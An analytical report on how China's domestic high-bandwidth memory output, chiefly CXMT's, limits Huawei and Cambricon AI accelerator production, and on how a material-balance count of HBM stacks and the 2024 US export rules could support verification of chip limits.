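# Verifying CXMT's high-bandwidth memory output as a limit on Chinese AI chip production

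## What high-bandwidth memory is and how it is made

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed close to a processor, which it supplies with data at very high speed. Most leading AI chips use it. According to *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026), only three companies make it at a globally competitive scale, and none of them is Chinese. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of ordinary memory, is trying to reach that scale. Since the United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, the number of AI chips that Chinese firms can build has come to depend heavily on how much HBM CXMT can make.

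Counting memory might therefore help to estimate how many AI chips China can make, or to enforce an agreed limit on that number. No agreement today requires CXMT or the Chinese government to report HBM output, so analysts estimate it from outside. Both analysts and any future inspectors need to know exactly what to count and at which point in the factory.

Factories make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, then cut each wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. The logic die does an AI chip's calculations. A stack is one finished HBM unit, usually 8 or 12 memory dies on top of a base die that connects them to the processor. An accelerator is the complete package of logic dies and memory, such as Huawei's Ascend 910C.

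### Why accelerators need fast memory

A processor can only calculate with data that has reached it, so its speed depends partly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can move each second. According to the market-research firm TrendForce (2025), the computing power of graphics processors, the most common AI chips, grew 60,000-fold over 20 years, while the bandwidth of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers and phones, grew only 100-fold. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. The phrase dates from 1994, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), which compares an AI chip to a factory whose workers stand idle because parts arrive too slowly.

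A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the accelerator has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed during training, and the KV cache, a record of the conversation so far. In *Scaling the Memory Wall*, an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) conclude that memory bandwidth, not computing power, limits most of this work.

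Suppose a chip must read 100 gigabytes (GB) of weights to generate each token. Memory that moves 4 terabytes per second (TB/s) can deliver them in 25 milliseconds, which caps a single conversation at 40 tokens a second. At 1.6 TB/s, the read takes 62.5 milliseconds and the cap falls to 16. A faster logic die would not raise either cap. Operators partly offset this limit by serving many users with each pass over the weights, but each extra user adds another KV cache to read.

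Training and prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt before it begins to answer, usually strain the logic die more than the memory. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer, as often short of memory bandwidth. Huawei now designs separate chips for prefill and decode.

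HBM is fast mainly because each stack has so many data lines; the individual lines are not especially fast. Recent generations have 1,024 lines per stack and the newest has 2,048, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by the leading manufacturer. A circuit board cannot fit that many wires in so little space, so memory and logic sit together on an interposer, a piece of silicon (or sometimes an organic material) with very dense wiring. The memory also has to sit right at the edge of the logic die, where room is scarce, so extra capacity has to come from stacking more memory vertically.

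### From wafer to accelerator

Production starts on an ordinary DRAM line, where machines build up the memory cells layer by layer. The usual measure of such a line is its wafer starts per month, the number of wafers the factory begins processing. Wafer starts alone are a poor guide to HBM output, partly because HBM dies store less per unit of area than ordinary DRAM dies. Patel and colleagues report that one manufacturer's ordinary DRAM held 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, while its HBM held only 0.16. Much of the difference comes from the space HBM dies need for vertical wiring.

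That wiring consists of through-silicon vias (TSVs), electrical connections that run straight through the die. Etching machines cut deep, narrow holes, and other tools line them and fill them with copper. Every memory die in a stack needs TSVs except the top one, which has nothing above it to connect to. To convert an ordinary DRAM line to HBM, a manufacturer mostly has to add equipment for making TSVs, so the industry now quotes HBM capacity as TSV capacity.

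Workers next test the wafer with fine probes that touch the contacts of each die to find which dies work. They then fix the wafer, which is about 775 micrometres thick, to a temporary carrier wafer so that it does not break during thinning. They grind it from the back to about 30 to 50 micrometres and etch away a little more silicon to expose the copper ends of the TSVs. They also add tiny metal bumps to both faces, whereas a die used on its own would need them on only one. A saw, laser or plasma tool then cuts the wafer into dies.

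When stacking the dies, the bonding machine has to place each one to within a few micrometres, because the TSVs are only around 40 micrometres apart. SK Hynix of South Korea joins the whole stack in one heating step and then fills the gaps with a moulding compound. Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies and press them together with heat, layer by layer. With either method, small failure rates compound. If 99% of bonds succeed, a stack with 8 bonds succeeds 92% of the time (0.99 to the eighth power) and one with 12 bonds 89% of the time. At 95% per bond, the figures drop to 66% and 54%. Real stacks do somewhat worse than this, because a slight unevenness that is harmless in one layer can add up over twelve.

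SK Hynix tests each finished stack because mounting a bad one would waste an expensive interposer. A packaging firm then mounts the good stacks and the logic dies side by side on the interposer to make an accelerator.

| Step | Also in ordinary DRAM? | What HBM adds |
|---|---|---|
| Building memory cells on the wafer | Yes | Larger dies for the same capacity |
| Forming TSVs | No | Deep etching, lining and copper filling |
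| Wafer test | Yes | Stricter demands on each die |
| Thinning | In part | Carrier wafer, exposed TSVs, bumps on both faces |
| Cutting | Yes | Very thin dies that crack easily |
| Stacking on a base die | No | The base die itself and precise bonding machines |
| Final test | In part | A test of the whole stack |
| Packaging beside the logic die | No | An interposer shared with the processor |

The rows marked "No" are the useful ones for outside observers, because a company with a large DRAM plant cannot produce HBM without access to TSV and stacking tools.

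Yield is the share of units that work, and a yield figure is only meaningful if the stage of production is given. Wafer tests give a yield of dies, stacking gives a yield of stacks, and packaging gives a yield of accelerators. In *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) give modelled estimates for CXMT's eight-high HBM3 of about 35% for the dies and 70% for stacking. Together, these imply that roughly 25 of every 100 memory dies end up in a working stack. An analyst who took 70% as the yield of the whole process would overstate output almost threefold.

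### Generations

HBM has gone through several generations since SK Hynix, working with the American chip designer AMD, made the first in 2013. A stack's capacity is the number of dies multiplied by the capacity of each. Eight 16-gigabit dies make 128 gigabits, or 16 GB. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a Micron stack of twelve 24-gigabit dies, which make 36 GB.

| Generation | Bandwidth per stack | Typical capacity per stack |
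|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | about 256 GB/s | 4 to 8 GB |
| HBM2E | 460 GB/s | 16 GB |
| HBM3 | 717 GB/s | 16 or 24 GB |
| HBM3E | 1,024 GB/s | 24 or 36 GB |
| HBM4 | 2,048 GB/s | 36 GB, with 48 GB to follow |

The bandwidths from HBM2E onwards are for SK Hynix's products. Other makers' products differ, sometimes by a lot. Micron, for example, advertises more than 2.8 TB/s for its HBM4. The name of a generation is only a rough guide to performance, and a count of stacks is of little use for estimating computing power unless it also gives their generation and height.

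### The companies

SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron account for 97% of the wafers that go into HBM, by AI Frontiers' count. They also dominate ordinary memory, with more than 90% of the world's DRAM, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem* by the Washington think tank CSIS.

CXMT ranks fourth among DRAM makers, some way behind the top three. The entrepreneur Zhu Yiming and the government of Hefei, a city in eastern China, launched it in 2016. City funds paid 14.4 billion yuan of the first phase's 18 billion yuan cost, and state investors together still hold more than 30% of the company. CXMT lost money for most of a decade and made its first annual profit in 2025. Its shares began trading in Shanghai on 27 July 2026 and rose 466% that day, making it the most valuable company on the mainland exchanges, according to Xinhua's *China's leading memory chipmaker CXMT surges 466 pct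 after blockbuster IPO* (2026).

Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT had capacity for about 265,000 wafer starts per month, of which only about 5,000 were for HBM. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has since begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Still, Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume.

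Huawei, which makes the leading Chinese line of accelerators, the Ascend series, is the main customer. The research group Epoch AI assumes in its model that Huawei receives 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and all of the HBM made by XMC, a much smaller producer in Wuhan. Huawei sells the memory under its own brand names and, as Downing notes, does not name the supplier.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei designs the logic dies and has relied on SMIC, China's leading foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs), to produce them in volume. According to the same analysis, the Korean and American memory makers keep TSV work and stacking in-house, while Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to do those steps for CXMT. HBM in China may therefore pass between several firms as wafers, dies and stacks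 before it is joined to a processor, and an inspector at CXMT's gate would not see all of it.

### The memory in Huawei's accelerators

| Accelerator | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Eight HBM2E stacks of 16 GB | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | Probably not HBM | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Four HBM stacks of 24 or 36 GB | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s |

The 910C was Huawei's most capable accelerator in 2025. Its successor comes in two versions, the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training. Both use the same logic die.

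Huawei's Eric Xu described the 950PR's memory as "low-cost HBM" when he announced the chip (Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). Epoch AI thinks it is more likely something close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones, which is slower than HBM and much easier to make. Epoch cites the chip's bandwidth, which is half that of the older 910C, and a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. It also considers a custom hybrid possible. The photograph may not be genuine, but the bandwidth figure comes from Huawei and fits LPDDR better. If Epoch is right, a limit on HBM would not restrict production of the 950PR.

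The 950DT is the version that uses scarce memory. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) relays a report that the first computing cluster built on it started work in November. The 950DT needs half as many stacks as a 910C, but they must be of a newer kind that is harder to make, and the 16 GB stacks that suit the 910C do not fit it. A million stacks of the right kind could equip at most 125,000 910Cs or 250,000 950DTs.

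### Declarations and material balance

Under an agreement to limit or monitor AI chips, inspectors would start from a declaration, a formal statement by a producer or a government of its capacity, output and stock. The natural way to test one is a material balance, a method that nuclear inspectors have long applied to uranium and plutonium. Over any period, the following should hold:

opening stock + production + imports = use + losses + closing stock

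In a hypothetical case, a country declares 100,000 HBM stacks in its warehouses on 1 January, produces 400,000 during the year and imports 50,000, which makes 550,000 to account for. Its packaging plants put 440,000 of them into 55,000 finished accelerators with eight stacks each, and another 30,000 fail a test or end up in faulty packages. On 31 December the warehouses should hold the remaining 80,000 stacks.

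Inspectors count 60,000 stacks. The missing 20,000 would be enough for 2,500 more accelerators of the same type, or 5,000 with four stacks each. They may have gone into undeclared chips, or the factory may have scrapped more than it recorded or produced less than it reported. The balance shows only the size of the gap, so inspectors still have to find the cause.

They also have to use the same unit throughout. Twenty thousand stacks of eight dies contain 160,000 memory dies, so a clerk who enters dies in one column and stacks in another can accidentally create or hide a discrepancy. Memory that is never recorded is a harder problem. If a second factory secretly makes 100,000 stacks and sends them to a secret packaging plant, the declared figures don't change and still balance.

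## Checking that memory limits Chinese AI chip output

Before using a count of HBM stacks to estimate accelerator output, an analyst has to check that memory is the scarcest part. If logic dies or packaging capacity run out first, some of the memory goes unused and the estimate will be too high.

Haijun Zhao, co-chief executive of SMIC, described the same problem in smartphones in November 2025. As TrendForce reported, phone makers without enough memory could not finish their phones even when they had the other parts, so some were ordering fewer chips from SMIC.

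### Output as a minimum

For one model of accelerator, yearly output is the smallest of three numbers:

output = min(L ÷ l, M ÷ m, P)

L is the number of good logic dies, and l is the number each accelerator needs. M and m are the corresponding numbers for memory stacks. P is the number of accelerators that packaging plants can finish. A 910C has two logic dies and eight memory stacks, so l is 2 and m is 8.

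Suppose a country has 2 million good logic dies, 4 million memory stacks and enough packaging capacity for 800,000 accelerators. Each 910C needs two logic dies and eight stacks, so the dies are enough for 1 million 910Cs but the stacks are enough for only 500,000. The country can therefore make 500,000, and more logic dies would not raise that number without more stacks.

If the supply of stacks grows to 10 million, there would be enough memory for 1.25 million accelerators, but packaging would still limit output to 800,000. An estimate based on an accurate count of stacks would then overstate output by 56%, though it would still be a correct upper limit. A treaty that capped memory at, for example, 7 million stacks (enough for 875,000 accelerators) would not reduce output.

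Inspectors could identify which part limits production by checking warehouse stocks. Factories use the scarcest part almost as soon as it arrives, and the others pile up. Inspectors would have to check each company and each accelerator model separately, because Huawei's spare memory does not help a rival that has none, and a memory stack that fits one accelerator may not fit another.

### Two forecasts for 2026

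In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for Huawei to make 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million if it had enough HBM to match all of the available advanced logic capacity.

Five million 910Cs contain 10 million logic dies. To make that many, SMIC would have to give Huawei a large part of its advanced production at the expense of phone chips, so five million is an upper bound. Even so, memory would remain the tighter limit unless logic capacity were only about one-seventeenth of the estimate.

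For 2025, when Huawei still had plenty of foreign memory, the same analysis found a much smaller gap, with output of 805,000 Ascends compared with 1,175,000 if HBM were unlimited. It also noted that in that year's trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. This suggests that HBM was the more serious shortage, though Beijing may also have asked for it because it thought Washington might agree.

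Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is five times as high as the memory-limited forecast, at 1.5 million Ascends.

| Accelerator | Units in 2026 | Memory | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Probably close to LPDDR | Press report of Huawei's shipping plan |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM | Estimate of the remaining stockpile and of smuggling in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Domestic HBM | Model of output at CXMT and XMC |
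| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | Speculative estimate of smuggling in 2026 |

Patel and colleagues' total covers domestic HBM only. They assumed no smuggling, expected Huawei to run out of foreign stacks by the end of 2025, and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Epoch's total includes 240,000 accelerators with domestic HBM, slightly fewer than Patel and colleagues forecast. The other 1.26 million units use the kinds of memory that the earlier forecast left out. About 60% of them are 950PRs and 40% depend on foreign stacks.

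Even the agreement on domestic HBM is partly a coincidence. The 240,000 950DTs contain four stacks each, or 960,000 in total, which is less than half of the 2 million in the earlier forecast. Epoch counts only Huawei's share of the supply, which explains some of the difference, and the newer accelerator needs half as many stacks.

The 2025 forecast was reasonable about how few accelerators domestic HBM would support, but it did not predict Huawei's total well. One of the broader claims by Patel and colleagues, that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, has held up better. On Epoch's numbers, the 950PRs and the 950DTs with domestic HBM come to 990,000.

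Neither forecast counts finished chips. Epoch's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units, but the match is weak confirmation because half of the total comes from a reported Huawei plan. The domestic HBM figure may also be too high. Huawei did not plan to release the 950DT until the fourth quarter, and Downing found in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume. If no accelerators used domestic HBM this year, Epoch's total would fall to 1.26 million.

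### Replacing HBM with slower memory

The 950PR has 60% less memory bandwidth than the 950DT. How much this matters depends on how many calculations the chip can do with each byte it reads.

Both versions can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Dividing this by the bandwidth gives the number of operations per byte needed to keep the logic busy:

- 950DT: 10¹⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹²) = 250 operations per byte
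- 950PR: 10¹⁵ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹²) = 625 operations per byte

An 8-bit weight takes up one byte, and the chip uses it in about two operations for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The 950DT therefore needs to process about 125 tokens at once, and the 950PR about 313. This is a simplification, because the chips also have to read data other than weights.

In prefill, the whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens with each pass over the weights. A long prompt keeps the logic of both versions busy, so they should finish it in about the same time.

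In decode, each conversation usually supplies only one token per pass, so the operator of a 950PR would need to run more than 300 conversations at once, each with its own KV cache to read. When memory bandwidth limits speed, a 950PR generates text at 40% of the speed of a 950DT.

Huawei can therefore save its scarce HBM for decode and lose little in prefill. Companies that aren't under export controls use this idea too. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 uses ordinary graphics memory, even though Nvidia has the world's largest allocation of HBM, and that the chip has similar computing power to the 950PR and the same bandwidth.

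The substitution has limits, because an AI service needs both stages. An operator with many 950PRs and few 950DTs would soon have to use 950PRs for decode, at less than half the speed. Patel and colleagues similarly objected that slower memory was unsuitable for large deployments and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Generating those attempts is mostly decode. This is a good argument that 950PRs are worth less than accelerators with HBM, but Huawei could still make them in large numbers.

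An inspector who counted only HBM would miss half of the Ascends in Epoch's estimate, but a smaller share of their total performance. The shares below follow from Epoch's unit numbers and each chip's specifications.

| Accelerator | Share of units | Share of computing power | Share of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 50% | 43% | 31% |
| 910C | 29% | 39% | 36% |
| 950DT | 21% | 18% | 33% |

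An HBM count therefore covers more than two-thirds of the capacity that matters most for decode, but little more than half of the capacity that matters for prefill. A limit on all AI chips would need another way to count 950PRs. Counting LPDDR would work poorly because most of it goes into phones and other ordinary devices, although a custom part made only for Huawei would be easier to track.

Huawei might return to HBM for all its accelerators. Epoch found no sign of LPDDR in the company's plans up to 2029, but noted that plans can change if the shortage is bad enough. New model designs that read less data per token would also make slower memory more attractive.

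### Prices, stocks and shipments in late 2026

If memory is the limit, Chinese chipmakers should be willing to pay far more than the usual price for it. Reuters' *Exclusive-China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported in September that they were buying HBM on the grey market at several times the price abroad. Its anonymous sources said that Huawei had raised the indicated price of a 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), and that Cambricon, a Beijing AI chip designer, had raised the price of its next model, the 690, by 20% to 30%. According to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, Cambricon responded that it had announced no price increase, which does not rule out an unannounced one.

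*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker put the price of one HBM3E unit at about $4,000 by November, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit means one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, more than two-fifths of the card's price, and roughly $14,000 of that would come from the increase over the year. The card's price rose by about $6,000 to $12,000, so memory alone could account for the whole rise, though the two increases cover different periods.

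A chipmaker has little reason to pay several times the world price for memory unless it has logic dies to go with it, or expects to have them soon. High prices are therefore some evidence that memory is the limit. They do not prove it, because HBM is short worldwide, smugglers charge for the risk they take, and some buyers may be hoarding.

Stan also relays that Huawei has asked some customers to find HBM themselves, and has told some that its next flagship, the 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. This is the most direct sign of a memory shortage, because if Huawei were short of logic dies, extra memory from customers would not help it build more accelerators. But Huawei may also want to pass on the legal risk of buying smuggled parts, and the account relies on anonymous sources and gives no quantities.

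Evidence about the older 910C is harder to interpret because Huawei built it from foreign stocks of both HBM and logic dies, and either could be running out. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that none were left to buy, and Reuters found that the chip's price had risen from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000 since the start of the year.

The price of the 950PR has also risen by about a third, from 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, which looks odd if it contains no HBM. LPDDR may have become scarce too, or Epoch may be wrong and the memory, which Huawei calls HiBL 1.0, may be a kind of HBM. A declaration based on Huawei's label could include memory for 750,000 accelerators, which a stricter definition would exclude. Inspectors would need to define HBM by how it is made, for instance as stacked dies joined by TSVs, and then examine a 950PR.

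*CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites two people who told Reuters that Chinese AI chipmakers could not get enough advanced memory to raise output. The article also says that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as "chip supply tightened", which could refer to logic dies as well as memory. *Chinese chipmaker Cabricon sees slowing of growth* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Cambricon's revenue growth had already slowed from about 160% year on year in the first quarter to 76% in the second, and mentions both supply constraints and competition.

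Cambricon's accounts show how the warehouse test might work. At the end of September the company held 11.67 billion yuan of inventory, 41% more than in June, according to 郑's *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍* (2026). That is more than its revenue of 9.53 billion yuan for the first nine months of the year. It also wrote off 502 million yuan, mainly because its stockpiled raw materials were getting old, as 每日经济新闻's *明年芯片出货超100万颗？* (2026) reports from a meeting with investors.

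A company's books might look like this if it had plenty of most parts and was waiting for one, or if it was buying ahead for a new product. The reports do not divide the inventory into memory, logic dies and finished chips. An inventory made up mostly of logic dies would suggest a memory shortage, while one made up mostly of HBM would suggest that something else was limiting production.

Shipment figures are no better. At the same meeting, Cambricon's chairman, Chen Tianshi, said the company had never told investors it would ship a million chips, but he gave no other number. Reports also disagree about when production of the 690 began. A Chinese brokerage cited by 观察者网 wrote in August that the chip, which carries HBM3, had entered mass production in early 2026. TrendForce relayed rumours that it would be delayed to the second half of the year and then produced only in limited quantities.

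Sales to a single customer can also be misleading. Reuters reported that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller designer, had doubled this year's shipments to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to 100,000 chips. Iluvatar had originally set aside some of these chips for its own use, so its production may have grown much less.

### The case for logic or packaging

Some analysts think logic dies limit output more than memory does. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) examined a phone processor that SMIC made on N+3, its most advanced process. It concluded that N+3 works for phone chips but would yield too few good dies to be viable for data-centre AI chips, which are much larger.

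A single defect can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. In a simple model, the yield of a die with area A is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone die with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die would have a yield of 12%.

Huawei has reduced this problem by making its dies smaller. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, and the 950 has two of about 400 mm². In Epoch's example, the change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so the number of good dies per wafer would more than triple. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* suggests that Chinese companies could achieve reasonable yields and large volumes by using smaller dies with advanced packaging.

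By a rough calculation, logic dies would be a tighter limit than memory only if yields were very low and SMIC also kept most of its N+3 capacity for phones and other customers. Epoch's estimate includes 1.07 million accelerators of the two 950 types, which need 2.14 million good logic dies. About 140 dies of 400 mm² fit on a standard 300 mm wafer, so SMIC would need about 3,600 wafers a month at a 35% yield and about 12,700 at 10%. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for about 60,000 wafers a month across its advanced processes in 2026, though only part of that can be N+3.

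The supply of logic dies might limit Cambricon's output even if memory limits Huawei's. According to TrendForce, Cambricon aimed to ship about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its 590 and 690 models. Tom's Hardware argues that SMIC's capacity and yields will decide how many Cambricon can make, since it competes with Huawei and the phone makers for the same wafers. It treats memory as a second obstacle. If so, a national count of HBM would overstate Cambricon's output, unless the company sold its spare stacks to Huawei.

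There is less evidence on whether packaging limits output. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes China's access to advanced logic, HBM and advanced packaging as severely constrained. All three can fall short of demand, but only the scarcest sets output at a given time. China has large packaging companies with decades of experience, and Epoch AI regards packaging as one of the country's strengths. Faulty packaging wastes memory even when packaging is not the limit. Epoch assumes a packaging yield of 80% in estimating how much of the foreign stockpile Huawei has used, so memory stacks for 100 accelerators produce 80 working ones.

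On balance, the evidence suggests that memory is the limit on Huawei's production of accelerators with HBM in 2026. Epoch assumes in its forecasts that this will continue through 2028, but notes that logic or packaging might limit production first. In that case, its figures for output from domestic HBM would be upper bounds.

### The change expected by 2028

Epoch AI also expects Huawei's main constraint to begin shifting from HBM supply to the performance of each chip by 2028. This forecast is about why Huawei produces less computing power than Nvidia, so HBM could still limit the number of accelerators.

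Epoch splits the gap into HBM supply and computing power per gigabyte. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the total gap is almost 200 times. Epoch expects the HBM gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows, while Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte rises to about 9 times. The total gap would then be about 100 times.

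To estimate computing power from a memory count, an analyst needs to know how much memory each accelerator contains. Ten million gigabytes of HBM would be enough for about 104,000 Ascend 950DTs with 96 GB each but only 69,000 with 144 GB, although the two versions have the same logic dies. The 960DT, due in early 2027, will have 288 GB, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The same memory would supply only about 35,000 of those, although each should have roughly twice the computing power of a 950DT.

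Huawei could also put less memory beside each logic die. It would then get more computing power from the same supply of HBM, but it would need more logic dies from SMIC, and at some point those would become scarcer than the HBM.

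## Counting foreign memory: the 2024 US controls, the stockpile and smuggling

A material balance begins with opening stock, and most of China's stock of HBM is foreign. Samsung supplied most of it, much of it in December 2024, after the United States had announced a new export rule but before exporters had to comply with it. Legal buying largely ended on the compliance date. The rule also defines HBM, and inspectors could use that definition.

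### The density threshold

On 2 December 2024 the United States announced that exporters would need a licence to send HBM to China. The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), does not set the limit by generation. The Bureau, which writes export controls for the Commerce Department, used a measure called memory bandwidth density:

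memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area in mm²

A stack needs a licence if its bandwidth density exceeds 2 GB/s per mm². The density is the stack's bandwidth divided by its footprint, or by the footprint of its package if the maker sells it in one. The Bureau limited density rather than bandwidth because chip designers could get around a bandwidth limit by using more, smaller stacks. For example, if the limit were 300 GB/s, a maker could replace one stack of 100 mm² and 400 GB/s with two of 50 mm² and 200 GB/s. Each would fall below the limit, but the density would still be 4 GB/s per mm².

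The memory in Huawei's 910C is well above the control threshold of 2 GB/s per mm². Its eight stacks supply 3.2 TB/s in total, or 400 GB/s each. SemiAnalysis reports that one manufacturer's HBM stores 0.16 gigabits per mm², at which a 16-gigabit die covers about 100 mm². A stack of that area has a bandwidth density of about 4 GB/s per mm², twice the threshold. A finished stack is slightly larger than the dies inside it, but even at 110 mm² its bandwidth density is 3.6 GB/s per mm². The stack would have to cover 200 mm² to fall outside the controls.

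The rule covers HBM2E, which the 910C uses. It also covers plain HBM2, since a stack with 256 GB/s of bandwidth would need an area of at least 128 mm² to stay within the limit. The Bureau wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit.

Some secondary accounts give a different threshold for control. Patel and colleagues write that the rule controlled anything more advanced than HBM2E, which would leave HBM2E itself uncontrolled. This is hard to reconcile with the rule's text and with what buyers did. The Samsung stacks that Chinese firms hurried to buy in December 2024 were largely HBM2E, and the firms had little reason to hurry if they could still buy it in January. The Next Platform gives the limit as 3.3 GB/s per mm² in *US Curbs HBM Exports To China*, while noting that it did not know the stack areas behind the calculation. That figure is in the rule, but as the ceiling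 for a licence exception, not the threshold for control.

The definition covers any DRAM with enough bandwidth density, whatever its maker calls it and whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standards. This would help classify the 950PR's memory, which Huawei calls HBM and Epoch AI thinks is closer to LPDDR. The chip has 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so if its memory parts are identical, they fall below the threshold only if their total area is at least 800 mm². An inspector could check this by measuring the parts and reading their bandwidth from a data sheet. Checking a definition based on TSVs would require X-raying the part or cutting through it, but that definition would also cover a stack that someone had deliberately made slow.

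The rule also applies to stacks that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea, because the US government claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. By default, the Bureau refuses licences to applicants headquartered in China but approves them for foreign companies operating there, so some HBM can still enter the country legally.

The rule took effect on the day it was announced, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM controls until 31 December. Sales in the four weeks between were legal, so they count as ordinary imports in a material balance, and a Chinese company would have no legal reason to hide them.

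### Legal imports after the deadline

The Bureau also created a licence exception for HBM that passes through a packaging plant in China on its way to an approved customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, last updated in February 2025, limits the exception to exporters headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, and to stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per mm². The stacks in the 910C exceed that limit at roughly 3.6 to 4, while a 100 mm² HBM2 stack with 256 GB/s would qualify at about 2.6.

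The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the packaging plant, with no distributors involved. The finished chips must stay below the performance limits for controlled AI chips, except under a separate temporary licence. If the plant belongs to an American or allied company, it confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the named designer. Any other plant must return the finished chips to the exporter, who counts the memory stacks in them and compares the total with the number shipped.

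If an exporter sends a plant 10,000 stacks and gets back chips that contain 9,850, the shortfall is 1.5%. Any shortfall above 1% is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before it sends the plant more memory or passes the chips on. If it cannot, it has 60 days from finding the discrepancy to report the quantities, the companies involved and the steps it has taken. The Bureau expected about ten such reports a year.

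This is a small material balance, already written into law, that private companies carry out for each shipment. The same 1% limit would be difficult to apply to Huawei's suppliers. Epoch AI assumes that 20% of Huawei's packages fail, so ordinary scrap would exceed the limit every time unless the plant also returned its faulty packages for counting.

The exception has its own code in the American licensing system (*NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71*, 2024), which should make shipments from the United States easier to identify. The code would help less with stacks shipped directly from South Korea to China, which would not normally appear in American export filings.

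A temporary general licence also lets some companies use Chinese suppliers for products whose final users are elsewhere. As published in 2024, it covers HBM until 31 December 2026.

Other HBM enters China inside finished chips. The HBM control does not apply to a package that contains both memory and logic if its main function is processing, though other rules cover such packages depending on their computing performance. The Bureau added that HBM fixed to a logic die that serves only as a control interface still counts as HBM, so a stack's base die does not exempt it from the control.

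Inspectors would need to count the memory in foreign accelerators separately. Eight stacks inside an imported accelerator are already in use and would not normally supply Huawei's production, so adding them to China's stock of loose memory would overstate that stock. Inspectors would still need to record them, because someone could remove the memory or import a package only for the HBM it contains.

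### Equipment controls and CXMT

The same rule restricts tools that CXMT needs to make its own HBM. It covers machines that etch TSV holes if they can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2% variation. The Bureau chose those figures to cover tools for volume production of advanced packages and exclude older processes. The rule also covers machines for the later etch that exposes the copper ends of the TSVs, if they can stop at a precise depth and correct for uneven grinding.

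American rules restrict supplies to plants in China that make "advanced-node" chips, and the 2024 controls changed which DRAM counts as advanced. The old definition was based on the size of the features on the die, so a factory could avoid the restrictions while stacking ordinary dies into HBM. Under the new definition, DRAM is advanced if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if it stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

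A stack's memory density is the combined storage of all its dies divided by the stack's footprint. One HBM die with 0.16 gigabits per mm² would be below the limit, but a stack of eight would have about 1.28 gigabits per mm², more than four times the limit. A factory that makes HBM can therefore fall under the restrictions even if each die is below the limit. If that building is connected to another so that production can take place across both, exporters must treat the second building as advanced too, unless they can show that it isn't.

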